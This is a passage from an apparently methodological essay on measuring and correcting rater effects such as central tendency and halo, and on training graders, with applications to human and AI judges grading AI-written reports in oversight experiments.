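Jin and Wang's 2018 model needs only one extra number per rater, a centrality weight that multiplies the shared thresholds. A weight of 3 turns A's thresholds into B's. Eckes and Jin (2021), in *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment*, fitted this model to ratings of essays from a German language test for university applicants. The weights of 18 trained raters ranged from 0.69 to 1.44. Severity and centrality were moderately correlated in this group and uncorrelated in another group of 12 raters, so knowing how strict a rater is does not show how they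 use the scale. Two raters had nearly the same severity (0.03 and −0.20 logits) but weights of 1.27 and 0.82.

The weight can be misleading, though. The rater with the highest weight gave an average grade of 4.52 on a scale from 2 to 5. This rater's grades were bunched near the top, a pattern called restriction of range, and the model had only one number to describe a narrow spread.

### Diagnosing central tendency

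The simplest diagnostic is the standard deviation of a judge's grades. If all the judges grade the same reports, a standard deviation much smaller than the other judges' suggests central tendency or restriction of range. A table of the judge's grades shows which of the two it is.

Another diagnostic is the spread of the judge's thresholds. A third is the correlation between the expected grades and the residuals from a model in which all judges share the same thresholds. A central judge grades good reports lower than expected and poor ones higher, so the correlation is negative. Researchers have treated a correlation below −0.30 as a warning.

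Infit is less dependable because central tendency usually lowers it but can also raise it. Jin and Eckes showed this by simulating 25 raters who graded 1,000 performances on four criteria, with two raters per performance. When two criteria were one logit easier than average and two were one logit harder, infit correlated −.71 with the raters' true centrality weights. When the differences were two logits, the correlation was +.60. A rater who gives middling grades on everything fails to give the high grades expected on easy criteria and the low grades expected on hard ones, and these departures from the model's expectations can raise infit just as erratic grading does.

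A rubric for AI-written reports could easily have such a range, with nearly every report doing well on clear prose and few doing well on original analysis. In the same simulations, the threshold spread and the residual correlation each correlated with true centrality at .98 in absolute size, and the plain standard deviation was nearly as good (.93 to .96). The simulated raters had weights from 0.17 to 3.69, a far wider range than among Eckes and Jin's real raters, so central raters will be harder to identify in practice.

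Threshold estimates also need more data than a small experiment may have. If a judge never gives a 1 or a 4, the model has no finite estimate for that judge's lowest and highest thresholds, so estimation fails for the judges with the strongest central tendency. The experimenter can instead count how often each judge gives each grade.

All of these diagnostics compare a judge with the rest of the panel. If all six overseers avoid the top grade, none of them stands out. To detect this, the experimenter has to compare the overseers with reference graders.

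### Regression to the mean

The natural comparison is the slope of an overseer's grades on the reference grades, which is how much the overseer's grade rises on average when the reference grade rises by one. A slope of 0.5 suggests compression, meaning that the overseer spreads the reports over half as much of the scale as the expert. (Random grading also flattens the slope, but a random grader uses the whole scale.)

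Errors in the reference grades also flatten the slope. If a single expert supplied the reference grades in the invented experiment and was as noisy as the overseers, an overseer who didn't compress the scale at all would have a slope of only 0.57, the same as one judge's generalizability coefficient. This is regression to the mean, and it makes any judge seem to compress the scale, because some reports get a high or low reference grade only because of the expert's error. Averaging the grades of three such experts would raise the slope to 0.80, still well below 1.

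Sorting reports into bands by their reference grades has the same problem, so Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one human rater's score and measured the AI judges against a second rater. The second rater's errors are unrelated to the sorting, so an AI judge that uses the scale the way that rater does should differ from that rater by about the same amount in every band.

The results differed between the four sets of essays:

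| Essay set | Change in the AI judges' scores, relative to the second rater, as quality rises | Range of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | −0.72 (all 11 judges negative) | 5 points |
| Set 2 | No compression | – |
| Set 7 | −3.28 (all 11 judges negative) | 12 points |
| Set 8, long narratives | +2.04 | 25 points |

The numbers are medians across the eleven judges. On set 8 the AI judges spread the essays more widely than the second rater did.

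Sunkavalli also calculated the slope for the first human rater against the second, as a check. It was positive on the two sets where the AI judges showed compression, but this may not strengthen the finding. Some essays are in the top band because the first rater happened to score them too high, so the first rater's scores there will exceed the second's even if the two use the scale identically. A third human rater would have made a better check.

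An experimenter with two experts can also estimate the size of the compression. Suppose that, when regressed on the first expert's grades, the overseer's grades have a slope of 0.29 and the second expert's have a slope of 0.57. The overseer then spreads the reports about half as widely as the second expert. Dividing one slope by the other cancels the effect of the first expert's errors, as long as the two experts don't make the same mistakes. With 60 reports, the difference between the slopes would have a standard error of about 0.12, so this much compression would just be detectable. With 20 reports, the standard error would be 0.21, which is too large to detect it.

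### Grades that judges skip

Thresholds can also be out of order. A judge with thresholds of −1 for a 2, 1 for a 3 and 0 for a 4 mostly uses three of the four grades, because a 3 is not the most likely grade at any quality. For a report of quality 0.5, this judge has a 35% chance of giving a 2, a 35% chance of giving a 4 and only a 21% chance of giving a 3.

Sachdeva and Boudol found disordered thresholds when nine AI models rated 5,990 social media comments. On most of the ten items, the models chose among five answers, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The thresholds were in order for four items, including respect and sentiment, but in no consistent order for three of the most serious items, which asked whether a comment dehumanizes people, calls for violence or calls for genocide. Yet the models agreed with each other more on the violence item than the human raters did.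 The models' Krippendorff's alpha was .758, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and the human raters' was .697 among the comments used for the comparison.

Judges can agree closely and still produce disordered thresholds. If they all go from "disagree" to "agree" without using the answer between them, they agree with one another, but the middle answer is useless. The comparison between agreement and thresholds is imperfect, though, because Sachdeva and Boudol calculated alpha on a separate set of 70 comments. They also estimated one set of thresholds per item for all nine models, so we can't tell whether every model skips answers or only some do.

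The usual remedy for unequal use of the scale is to merge neighbouring grades. The problem isn't limited to AI judges, since the dataset's human ratings for the violence and genocide items had already been reduced to two answers. In an oversight experiment, grades should be merged after a pilot and before the main study, because merging them later could change which protocol looks better.

A judge can also be strict at just one point on the scale. Suppose an organization acts on reports that get at least a 3, and judge C has thresholds of −2, 1 and 1. These average 0, like A's, so the two judges have the same overall severity. But a report of quality 1 gets at least a 3 from A 83% of the time and from C only 66% of the time. C's strictness about giving a 3 doesn't show in the average because C is more generous than A about giving a 2 instead of a 1.

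*When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes a many-facet model with a separate adjustment for each combination of judge and threshold. In a simulation and an analysis of real data, differences between judges' thresholds affected the distribution of scores and who passed. Ignoring these differences biased the estimates of the thresholds and of overall severity, and the new model fitted essay ratings better than the standard one. With only 60 grades per judge, it may be more practical to report the share of reports that each overseer passes and the share that the experts pass.

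### Smaller differences between protocols

Compression makes a useful protocol look less useful. Suppose an AI critique reveals a serious flaw in a report, and judges A and B both lower their assessment of its quality from 2 to 0. A's average grade drops by 1.17, from 3.67 to 2.50, but B's drops by only 0.65, from 3.15 to 2.50, so B's use of the scale hides almost half of the effect. B's grades also have less random variation, but not by enough to compensate, and detecting the effect equally well takes nearly twice as many grades from judges like B.

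Adding a constant to B's grades doesn't help, because it shifts the grades under both protocols equally and leaves the difference at 0.65. If the reports are evenly spread around quality 0, the constant would be zero anyway, since B's generosity to poor reports cancels B's harshness to good ones. Linear equating can stretch B's grades so that the difference is about the right size, but it stretches the chance variation too, so it doesn't reduce the number of grades needed.

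Compression can also make an overseer look accurate. If the reference grade is 3 for 42 of the 60 reports, an overseer who gives every report a 3 matches the experts 70% of the time without detecting any bad reports. Results for the best and worst reports should therefore appear separately from the overall agreement rate.

### When nearly every report gets the top grade

When AI writing is fluent, nearly all the grades can fall at one end of the scale, as with the many 7s for the news summaries. Pairs of raters gave exactly the same grade for factual accuracy 68.5% of the time, but their quadratic weighted kappa was only .50 for factual accuracy and .31 for coherence. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the low kappas to the skewed grades. When nearly everything gets a 7, raters often agree by chance, and kappa is adjusted to exclude chance agreement.

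The rubric probably contributed to the unequal use of the scale. A summary earned a 7 for coherence if it was "perfectly clear", which is easy for a modern language model. For accuracy, any unsupported statement, however small, limited the grade to 5, while a summary without errors or misleading implications earned a 7. Raters therefore had almost no reason to give a 6 for accuracy, so the thresholds could be out of order even if the raters were careful.

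If every judge gives a report the top grade on every criterion, the Rasch model cannot estimate its quality, because a higher quality would always fit the grades better. Criteria that every report satisfies also shrink the differences between reports' average grades. If two of five criteria always receive a 4, two reports that differ by one grade on each of the other three differ by only 0.6 in their averages. The experimenter can drop those criteria or raise the standard for a 4, for example by requiring that the judge has traced the main figures to their source.

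A judge with widely spaced thresholds is useful when all the reports are good, because the judge's reluctance to give the top grade helps separate them. Between reports of quality 2 and 5, judge B's average grade rises by 0.73, while judge A's rises by only 0.32 because A already gives most of the weaker ones a 4. Across a broad mix of reports, the same reluctance can look like central tendency.

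Top grades may also mean that the judges can't see what is wrong. An experimenter can test this by including equally fluent reports in which the experts have confirmed serious errors. If these also get 4s, the other reports' high grades are not evidence that those reports are sound.

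## Halo between rubric criteria

Suppose the rubric in the invented experiment has five criteria, including statistics, sources and prose, and judge A gives report 12 a 4 on all of them. The report may be good in every respect, or A may have liked the prose and read everything else generously. Only the second is an error, but A's grades would be the same in both cases.

### True and illusory halo

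William Cooper's 1981 review of halo research distinguishes true halo from illusory halo. True halo is agreement between criterion grades that comes from the work. Illusory halo is agreement that arises when a single impression leads the judge to give similar grades on several criteria.

Thorndike already needed this distinction in 1920, when he called the correlations in officers' ratings "too high and too even". For three of the raters, physique correlated on average .31 with intelligence, .39 with leadership and .28 with character. Calling a correlation too high requires an estimate of how high it should be. Thorndike argued that general ability as an officer and technical skill as a flyer could hardly correlate above .40, because flying is a specialized skill, and he attributed anything higher to the rater. That estimate came from outside the ratings, and nobody has a similar one for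 the statistics and sources of AI-written reports.

A judge's own grades can't supply it. Leave severity aside, and say that the variance of a grade on one criterion has these parts:

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| The report's general quality | 0.20 |
| Its real strength or weakness on this criterion | 0.12 |
| The judge's general impression of the report, beyond its quality | 0.10 |
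| Errors on this criterion alone | 0.14 |

The upper two add up to the 0.32 for reports in the invented experiment, and the lower two add up to the 0.24 for judges' disagreements about particular reports. One judge's grades on two criteria then have a correlation of (0.20 + 0.10) / 0.56, which is 0.54. The correlation would also be 0.54 if general quality accounted for 0.30 and the judge's impression for 0.

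A low correlation doesn't rule out illusory halo either. Lance, Fisicaro and Lapointe (1990), in *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings*, discuss several studies in which the ratings correlated less than the true qualities did. Random error is enough to produce this. In the table, the reports' true qualities on two criteria correlate at 0.20 / 0.32, or 0.63. The grades correlate at only 0.54, even though the judge's impression supplies 18% of the variance.

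In the experiment *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated sets of videotapes that differed widely in true halo. The correlations in their ratings changed reliably only when the differences in true halo were extreme. The review *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* suggests a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research, partly because nobody has separated true from illusory halo.

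The ambiguity arises in AI evaluation, for example in the news summary grades that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalyzed. The grades on the four criteria had an average Cronbach's alpha of .85 (alpha estimates how consistent the criteria are as repeated measurements of one quality), and a single factor explained them almost perfectly. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish took this as support for using one quality score per summary, but raters who based all four grades on one impression would produce the same result.

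### Measuring halo

Saal and colleagues found four measures of halo. Two of them, the correlations between criteria and a factor analysis of those correlations, cannot separate true from illusory halo, for the reason above.

Another measure of halo is the spread of one judge's grades within one report. Grades of 4, 4, 3, 4 and 4 have a standard deviation of only 0.4, which might mean halo. But a perfect judge would give a uniformly good report the same grades, so the measure is useful only for comparing judges who graded the same reports. It also misses halo that raises every grade equally. If a judge who would otherwise give 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2 likes the report and gives 3, 4, 3, 4 and 3, the spread doesn't change.

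The remaining measure is the interaction between judge and report, which is large when judges disagree about whole reports, even if one of them is right.

Comparing grades from different judges is more informative, because if judge A grades the statistics and judge B grades the prose of the same reports, A's impression cannot affect B's grades. In the invented numbers, A's statistics grades correlate at 0.54 with A's own prose grades and at 0.36 with B's. The difference of 0.18 is the share of variance that comes from a judge's general impressions. With 60 reports, the difference for a single pair of judges would have a standard error of roughly 0.1, so the experimenter should average over all the judges and criteria.

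Residual halo applies the same idea to the Rasch model by correlating one judge's residuals across criteria. If A's grades for statistics and prose are both higher than predicted on the same reports, A probably has halo. If we treat grades as continuous for simplicity, the average residual correlation in the invented example is 0.17 when all six judges grade every report. Without illusory halo, it would be about −0.10 rather than 0, because the residuals also contain each report's real strengths on some criteria and weaknesses on others.

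The method fails when only one judge grades each report. The report's quality estimate then comes entirely from that judge's five grades, including the halo, so the average residual correlation is −0.25 however much halo the judge has. Many of the news summaries had only one rater. Their residual correlations averaged about −0.21, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish concluded that the criterion grades were close to independent once quality was accounted for, but that check had little chance of finding halo.

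Neither comparison detects halo that all the judges share. If the prose impresses all six, the model counts their impression as quality.

### One impression counted five times

Halo makes grades look more reliable than they are. In an invented example, one judge's grades on five criteria have an alpha of 0.85, but if a second judge graded the same reports, the two judges' five-criterion averages would correlate at only 0.64. The first judge's general impression of a report affects all five grades, so alpha includes that impression as if it were part of the report's quality.

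Lengthening a rubric widens the gap between alpha and the correlation between the two judges' averages. Going from five criteria to twenty raises alpha to 0.96 but the correlation only to 0.66. An experimenter who adds criteria until alpha looks excellent mostly gets a more precise measure of one judge's opinion.

Agreement between judges is better evidence, but it does not rule out halo. The review *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* describes a study of ten nursing homes in which independent raters agreed significantly, yet their ratings still showed halo and leniency.

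### AI judges and trained raters

Sunkavalli tested whether AI judges show more halo than trained human raters, and got opposite results from two comparisons. In the audit of essay grading, the twelve AI judges graded each Portuguese essay on five criteria in a single call, and their residual halo averaged .26. That dataset had only one human score per criterion, so Sunkavalli took the human baseline from two sets of English essays with two trained raters each. These raters had almost no residual halo on one set and .26 on the other, for an average of .15.

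Sunkavalli had decided beforehand that a difference above .10 would count as the AI judges showing more halo than humans. The AI judges' average exceeded this threshold by .016, and five of the twelve exceeded it individually. Sunkavalli had not specified whether the average or the individual results would decide the question.

Sunkavalli first compared Portuguese essays graded under one rubric with English essays graded under another. After an independent reviewer objected, Sunkavalli had eleven AI judges grade the English essays on the same criteria as the human raters, which took 7,700 more calls, and then fitted one Rasch model per set that included both the human and AI raters.

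| Comparison | AI judges | Trained human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Different essays and rubrics | .15 to .49, mean .26 | .00 to .07 on set 7, .26 on set 8 |
| Same essays and rubric, set 7 | .07 to .36, median .19 | .36 and .47 |
| Same essays and rubric, set 8 | .27 to .58, median .37 | .53 and .59 |

When compared with human raters on the same essays, no AI judge had more halo than the more halo-prone of the two raters, and on set 7 no judge had more than either rater. Sunkavalli replaced the original finding with this one but regards the question as unresolved until someone registers and repeats the same-essay comparison. He admits that he might not have run the extra check if the first comparison had found no difference.

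The human raters' figures changed most. The same people grading the same kind of essay had a residual halo of .00 to .26 when the model included only them and .36 to .59 when it also included AI judges. We would expect roughly this change, because with only two raters in the model, half of each rater's impression goes into the estimate of the essay's quality and disappears from the residuals. In the invented numbers, a judge with the same halo would have a residual correlation of 0.04 in a panel of two and 0.20 in a panel of thirteen.

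The second comparison probably favours the AI judges for another reason. Eleven of the thirteen raters were AI models, so the quality estimates mostly reflect how AI models grade. If both humans rewarded something that did not affect the AI judges' grades, the human grades would exceed the prediction on every criterion, which would look like halo. On the Portuguese essays, the human scores had a residual halo of .48, higher than that of all but one of the twelve AI judges. A fairer test would estimate quality from a separate panel with equal numbers of humans and AI models.

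Differences between AI judges in the same statistical model are easier to interpret. On the Portuguese essays, the five Claude Sonnet and Opus versions had a residual halo of .15 to .22, while Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B and Nova Pro had .38. From Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite, agreement with the human scores rose from .18 to .33, but halo also rose from .25 to .49, so an experimenter who checked only agreement would have seen only an improvement.

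### Grading one criterion at a time

The old remedy for halo in employment psychology was to rate everyone on one ability before starting on the next, as *Procedures in employment psychology* advises. The judge then compares people on a single trait instead of forming an overall judgment of each person. With long reports, a human judge would have to go back to each one several times.

For an AI judge, the equivalent is a separate call for each criterion. Sunkavalli tried this with six inexpensive models on 125 Portuguese essays. Residual halo fell for five of the six models, and the median fell from .31 to .16. The test was added to the study later and didn't include the more expensive judges or long texts. Some of the drop may come from random variation, because a chance high grade on the first criterion can pull up the rest in a single call, whereas separate calls vary independently. Sunkavalli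 doesn't report whether the separate grades were also closer to the human ones.

Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, asked three AI models to grade 140 essays by learners of English on ten criteria, with a separate prompt for each criterion, and to give each essay one overall grade. For the three criteria they report in detail, GPT-4.1's overall grade predicted the human criterion scores better than its criterion grades did. On the writer's willingness to communicate, the overall grade correlated with the human scores at .91 and the criterion grade at .34. For the other two models, this was true of only one of the three criteria.

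The human scores may explain this. Twelve raters graded each essay as a whole before grading it on three criteria, and their overall scores correlated with the criterion scores at .98 to .99. When the human scores used as the standard have this much halo, true or illusory, a judge that forms only a good general impression of each essay will look accurate on every criterion.

Bannò and colleagues address halo by scoring profiles. They put every criterion on a common scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across essays, and subtract each criterion score from the essay's average. If an essay scores 1 on four criteria and −1 on sources, its average is 0.6 and its sources score is 1.6 below that. A criterion counts as a weakness if it falls below the essay's average by more than one standard deviation of such gaps, and the judge is tested on whether it finds the same weaknesses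 as the reference. A judge that grades every criterion on a general impression can't identify these weaknesses, because the subtraction removes that impression.

Both models and humans did poorly by this standard. On a measure where random guessing scores about 12 and perfect performance scores 100, GPT-4.1 averaged 34 for finding weaknesses and a single human rater averaged 31. For finding strengths, Llama 3.1 70B averaged 36 and the human 35. The other models were usually worse than the human, and two human raters together did better than all three models. The models are old, but the low scores for a single trained rater suggest that profiles are hard to measure reliably. The invented numbers are consistent with this. With those numbers, one judge's view of a report's particular strengths has a reliability of 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.14), or 0.46, and three judges are needed to reach 0.72.

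Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three recent low-cost AI judges on 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, with one criterion per request and with the whole rubric at once. They mainly asked whether cheaper classifier-like models could replace these judges, and they reached the same answer in both modes. This suggests that the choice of mode matters little for accuracy on short texts such as chatbot replies, though they did not measure halo. They also note that separate requests raise the cost by a much smaller factor than the number of requests. This advantage may be smaller for long reports, since every request has to include the whole text.

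Shorter instructions may help when a model grades several criteria in one call. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, found that Llama 3.1 70B agreed better with human graders on six criteria when the prompt only named them (.32) than when it described each level in full (.24). For a single overall grade, agreement was higher with the full description (.60 against .53). They suspect that the descriptions interfere with one another, but they did not test full descriptions one criterion at a time.

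The order of the criteria can also affect halo. Saal and colleagues mention a 1949 study in which traits correlated more when they were closer together on the rating form. Giving each judge the criteria in a different order is easy and stops the same two from always being next to each other.

### Dividing a long report between judges

School examination boards can send the answers in one script to different markers, so that a brilliant first answer can't improve the mark for the second. This takes almost no extra time, because each marker reads only one answer per script. Each marker's severity and general impression then affect only one part of the total.

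A long report is harder to divide. Suppose a grader spends an hour and a half reading the report and half an hour grading it on the five criteria. The table gives the error variance of a report's average grade, still leaving severity aside.

| Plan for one report | Hours | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| One judge grades all five criteria | 2 | 0.128 |
| Five judges grade one criterion each | 8 | 0.048 |
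| Four judges grade all five criteria | 8 | 0.032 |

Dividing the criteria among four judges is worthwhile only if each judge can skip most of the report. If every judge has to read all of it, eight hours of grading is better used by having each judge grade every criterion, because their separate impressions average out and each criterion gets four grades instead of one.

A judge can grade some criteria after reading only part of a report. For the statistics, the methods, the results and the agent's data files might be enough. Other criteria, such as consistency, require reading the whole report. If the summary claims a 40% improvement and a table on page 30 gives 14%, a judge who reads only one of them will miss the discrepancy. One workable plan is for one judge to read everything and grade the argument, consistency and prose, while another checks the statistics and sources without seeing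 the first judge's grades. If the first judge takes two hours and the second takes one, grading takes three hours instead of two.

### Polish that hides a factual failure

A report graded 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1 on five criteria averages 3.4, so an organization that acts on any report averaging at least 3 will act on it even if the 1 is for invented data. The organization can avoid this by requiring a minimum grade on each criterion. But that rule works only if the overseer gives the 1, and an overseer impressed by the report's performance on the other four criteria may give a 3.

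Saal and colleagues describe a distinction by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson between strong and weak halo. In strong halo, a general impression changes a judgment that the judge had enough information to make independently. In weak halo, it affects the judgment only where the information is ambiguous. Weak halo seems the greater danger for overseers, who lack expert knowledge. An overseer who can't tell whether a regression is sound may well rely on how competent the report seems. A rule to grade each criterion separately won't help that overseer much, because they still lack the information to judge the regression.

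An experiment can measure either kind directly. The experimenter produces two versions of each report, one in polished prose and one in clumsy prose, with the same data, analysis and sources. Three judges grade the polished version and three grade the clumsy one, and each judge gets the polished version of half the reports. Any difference in the statistics grades must come from the prose. With 60 reports, that difference would have a standard error of about 0.05 of a grade, so the experiment would detect even a modest effect. Unlike the residual method, it also detects halo that all six judges share.

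Researchers can vary length in the same way. In the study by Kucia and colleagues, human graders' overall scores for school essays correlated at .71 with the number of words. Longer school essays may actually be better, since a weak writer often has little to say. An AI agent can easily produce another ten pages, so length is much weaker evidence of quality in its reports.

Reference grades also need protection from halo. If one expert grades all five criteria, any halo in that expert's grades becomes part of the standard, and an overseer who shares the expert's general impression will seem to understand the statistics even if they don't. It is probably worth paying a separate expert to grade the one or two criteria where a failure would do the most harm.

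## Training and calibrating judges

Equating and the Rasch model correct grades that judges have already given. Testing organizations also try to prevent differences between judges by training them until they apply the rubric in the same way. An oversight experiment can train its reference graders like this, but it has to be more careful with overseers, because training can teach them the expertise they are supposed to lack.

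### A scoring programme step by step

ETS, the American organization that makes the GRE and TOEFL tests, has described how it scores essays, recorded speech and other open answers. *Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, 2010) is a short overview. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2021) is more detailed and includes two case studies.

Experts first choose benchmark papers, real answers that illustrate each score, and agree on how to score them. McCaffrey and colleagues want these papers to include different ways of earning the same score, as well as off-topic answers and others that are hard to score. A trainer then goes through the rubric and the benchmark papers with new judges and explains why each paper got its score.

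Next, the judges practise scoring, alone or as a group, on a set of papers that experts have already scored. The trainer asks for everyone's scores, reveals the experts' score and explains the reasons for it. Finally, each judge takes a qualifying test alone. A judge who agrees with the experts too rarely gets more training and a second attempt, and a judge who fails twice can't score during that shift. Judges who pass must qualify again at the start of every shift.

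During live scoring, judges work in teams of six to ten under an experienced scoring leader. The leader rereads a random sample of each judge's papers and discusses any wrong scores with the judge. The programme also mixes in check papers, which have established scores and which judges can't tell from ordinary papers. In one of the case studies by McCaffrey and colleagues, every 20th paper was a check paper and each leader supervised 12 experienced judges. In the other, where judges scored only once a year, every tenth paper was a check paper and each leader supervised six judges. If a judge's errors persist, the programme can remove the judge, cancel all their scores and have others rescore the papers.

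Each check compares a judge with something different, so each has its own blind spot.

| Check | What it compares a judge's scores with | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading by the leader | One experienced person's scores | That person's own errors |
| Hidden check papers | Scores that experts agreed in advance | Trouble with borderline work, because experts pick clear examples |
| Double scoring | Another judge's scores | Mistakes that both judges make |
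| Rescoring old papers | Earlier judges' scores | Errors that the earlier judges also made |

Qualifying tests seem to predict a judge's accuracy better than credentials do. In one large assessment of written answers, scorers' results on qualifying tests predicted how accurately they later scored, but their education and experience did not.

Long reports make the procedure hard to copy. A qualifying test of ten reports would take each judge 20 hours, and it would still do a poor job of separating strong judges from weak ones. Suppose a judge must match the experts on at least seven of the ten reports to pass. A judge who matches the experts 80% of the time in the long run has an 88% chance of passing, and a judge who matches them 60% of the time has a 38% chance. If each gets a second attempt on ten new reports, the chances rise to 99% and 62%.

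Hidden check reports would also be too few to measure a judge's severity well. In the spiral plan each judge grades 20 reports, so if one in ten is a check, each judge gets only two. Even with exact reference grades, the estimate of a judge's severity would have a standard error of 0.35 of a grade, more than the typical judge's distance from average severity (0.28).

The rules for removing or retraining judges depend on a large pool. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging judges below the 2.5th or above the 97.5th percentile on each measure, such as severity. In a pool of a thousand, this flags 50 judges per measure. In a panel of six, it always flags the most lenient and the most severe judge, even if they hardly differ. A fixed limit, such as half a grade from the experts' average, makes more sense for a small panel.

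Scoring programmes also review their check papers. In the first case study, judges' scores triggered a review if fewer than 60% of them matched the established score, since that score might be wrong or unclear. An oversight experiment shouldn't apply this rule to overseers' grades. Overseers will miss a well-hidden flaw, so few of their grades will match the established one, and the rule would discard the reports that test them best. Disagreement among the experts is a better reason to drop a report.

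### Warning judges about errors or teaching them a standard

Rater error training is the older approach, which employers used for staff appraisals. The trainer explains leniency, halo and central tendency and tells judges to avoid them. Their ratings then show less of these patterns, but experiments by Walter Borman and Elaine Pulakos between 1975 and 1984 found that the training had virtually no effect on accuracy.

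Warning judges about rater effects can make their grades look better without making them more accurate. A judge warned about halo can appear to avoid it by giving a report different grades on different criteria, whether or not the report is uneven. In the invented numbers for halo, one judge's grades on two criteria correlate at 0.54. If the judge responds to a warning by varying the grades at random, adding 0.10 to the variance of each, the correlation falls to 0.45, which looks like an improvement. But the share of the variance that comes from the report's quality also falls, from 0.57 to 0.48. Similarly, a judge who lowers every grade after a warning about leniency will look less lenient, even if the reports deserved high grades.

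Frame-of-reference training teaches judges the scoring standard, so that they all have the same idea of what a 2 or a 3 is. According to *Beyond rating accuracy* (2024), Bernardin and Buckley proposed it in 1981 because error training had produced inconsistent results. The trainer explains what performance at each level looks like on each criterion, and the judges rate examples and learn how their ratings compare with the experts'. The benchmark papers and practice sets at ETS serve the same purpose.

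Two meta-analyses cover this research. *Rater training for performance appraisal*, by Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), sorted studies into four kinds of training: error training, frame-of-reference training, training in the dimensions to be rated, and training in observing behaviour. It also separated four outcomes, which were halo, leniency, rating accuracy and observation accuracy. This matters because error training can look successful in a study that measures only halo and leniency.

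*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated an earlier analysis with more than four times as many studies and concluded that frame-of-reference training is an effective way to improve accuracy. Most of this research concerns employee appraisals, so the size of the benefit for grading long reports is uncertain.

Research on training judges usually measures accuracy by how closely their ratings match experts' ratings of the same performances. The training therefore teaches judges the standard that researchers use to test them. A reference grader needs to learn that standard, but matching it doesn't show that trained judges would notice anything the experts missed.

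One later experiment tested the components of frame-of-reference training separately against a more demanding control group. Repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on those ratings improved it further. Teaching judges the content of the standard increased their agreement with one another but not their accuracy. If that holds for reports, an experimenter with three hours for training should spend most of them on practice with feedback and little on explaining the rubric.

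### What training leaves unchanged

Training doesn't make judges interchangeable. In 1998 Sara Weigle studied 16 people who scored essays for an English placement examination at the University of California, Los Angeles, half of whom were new to the work. After training, most of them scored more consistently, but they still differed significantly in severity. Challen and Zilles cite other studies in which training did not eliminate the spread between graders, as well as a study of 28 graders of programming work who had close to no agreement despite sharing a rubric. The graders were also inconsistent when they regraded the same work.

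Greater consistency is still valuable. In the invented experiment, if training halved the judges' disagreements about particular reports but did not change their severity, the dependability of one judge would rise from 0.50 to 0.62, and then correcting for severity would raise it further to 0.73. If training removed the differences in severity but left the disagreements, dependability would reach only 0.57.

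A consistent judge who is a little strict should probably stay that way. Telling the judge to be more generous is a form of error training, and it would invalidate any offset estimated from earlier anchor reports.

Feedback about a particular report is more useful. At ETS, a wrong score leads to a conversation about how the judge understood the rubric. Suppose judge B gives a report a 2 because two of its references have the wrong year, but the experts consider these errors minor. From the conversation, B learns that such errors alone don't lower a report from a 3 to a 2, and can apply this to later reports.

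### Short calibrations in two recent experiments

Few research projects can train judges for days. Zhi, Long and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?*, tested whether AI-written interpretations help people understand poems. Two graders with English degrees scored the answers of 400 participants. They first held two-hour training sessions in which they scored answers from pilot studies and agreed on how to interpret the rubric. Both then independently scored 70 participants' answers, drawn equally from the three conditions of the experiment.

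The graders agreed 85.4% of the time on whether a participant had correctly identified a feature of the poem. Much of that agreement could be chance if most answers were correct. If 85% were, two graders who each marked a random 85% of answers correct would agree about 75% of the time. On the quality of the interpretation and the writing, the intraclass correlation was 0.76. This version of the correlation counts differences in severity as error, so it corresponds to the dependability of a single grader. That is a good result, but all these figures were measured after the training, so they don't show how much of the agreement the training produced.

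Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, recruited 309 people with postgraduate degrees through the online platform Prolific to grade essays on blockchain, carbon capture and gene editing, and excluded 23 who failed a comprehension check. Each grader read two example essays with suggested scores and reasons for them, and then scored five essays from 0 to 10 on overall quality and five criteria. Three or four graders scored each essay, without knowing whether its writer had been allowed to use AI.

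This method takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but it lacks the practice and feedback that seem to matter most. The examples also covered only part of the scale. The stronger essay had scores from 6 to 9 and the weaker one from 4 to 8, so the graders had no example of a score below 4 and would have to guess when scoring a very bad essay.

Graders were more likely to win a $10 bonus if their scores resembled those of others who had graded the same essay. This discourages careless grading, but it pays people to predict others' scores. A grader who spots a subtle mistake about gene editing, and suspects that the others will miss it, is more likely to win the bonus by ignoring it. The safest prediction for an unfamiliar essay is probably a middling score, so the bonus may also encourage central tendency. In an oversight experiment, a bonus for matching the experts would be better, as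 long as the overseers don't learn the experts' grades until the end.

Contractor and Reyes also had an AI model, Claude Fable 5.1, grade every essay, partly because their human graders might have limited expertise in these technical subjects. The model graded each criterion in a separate request, using the same two examples, scores and reasons that the people got. Sharing the examples puts the human and AI graders on a similar scale, but any mistake in the suggested scores then affects both.

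### What discussion adds

Judges in an ETS training session discuss papers that experts have already scored, so their scores move toward an established standard. If nobody had scored the papers beforehand, discussion could only bring the judges into agreement with one another.

*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes a university course in which an AI system conducted the oral exams and Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 graded the transcripts. Each model gave scores from 0 to 4 on five criteria. It then received the other two models' scores, reasons and supporting quotations, without being told which models had written them, and could revise its own scores.

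In the first group of 36 students, the three models gave identical scores on 29% of the criteria before this exchange and 74% after it. In the second group, of 37 students, the share rose from 49% to 86%. These figures compare the models only with one another, so they don't measure accuracy. Ipeirotis and Rizakos say they can't rule out that the models converged on a wrong answer, though they think the models changed their scores because of evidence. In one example, a model lowered a score after another pointed out that the student had never worked through the second-order effects of a project.

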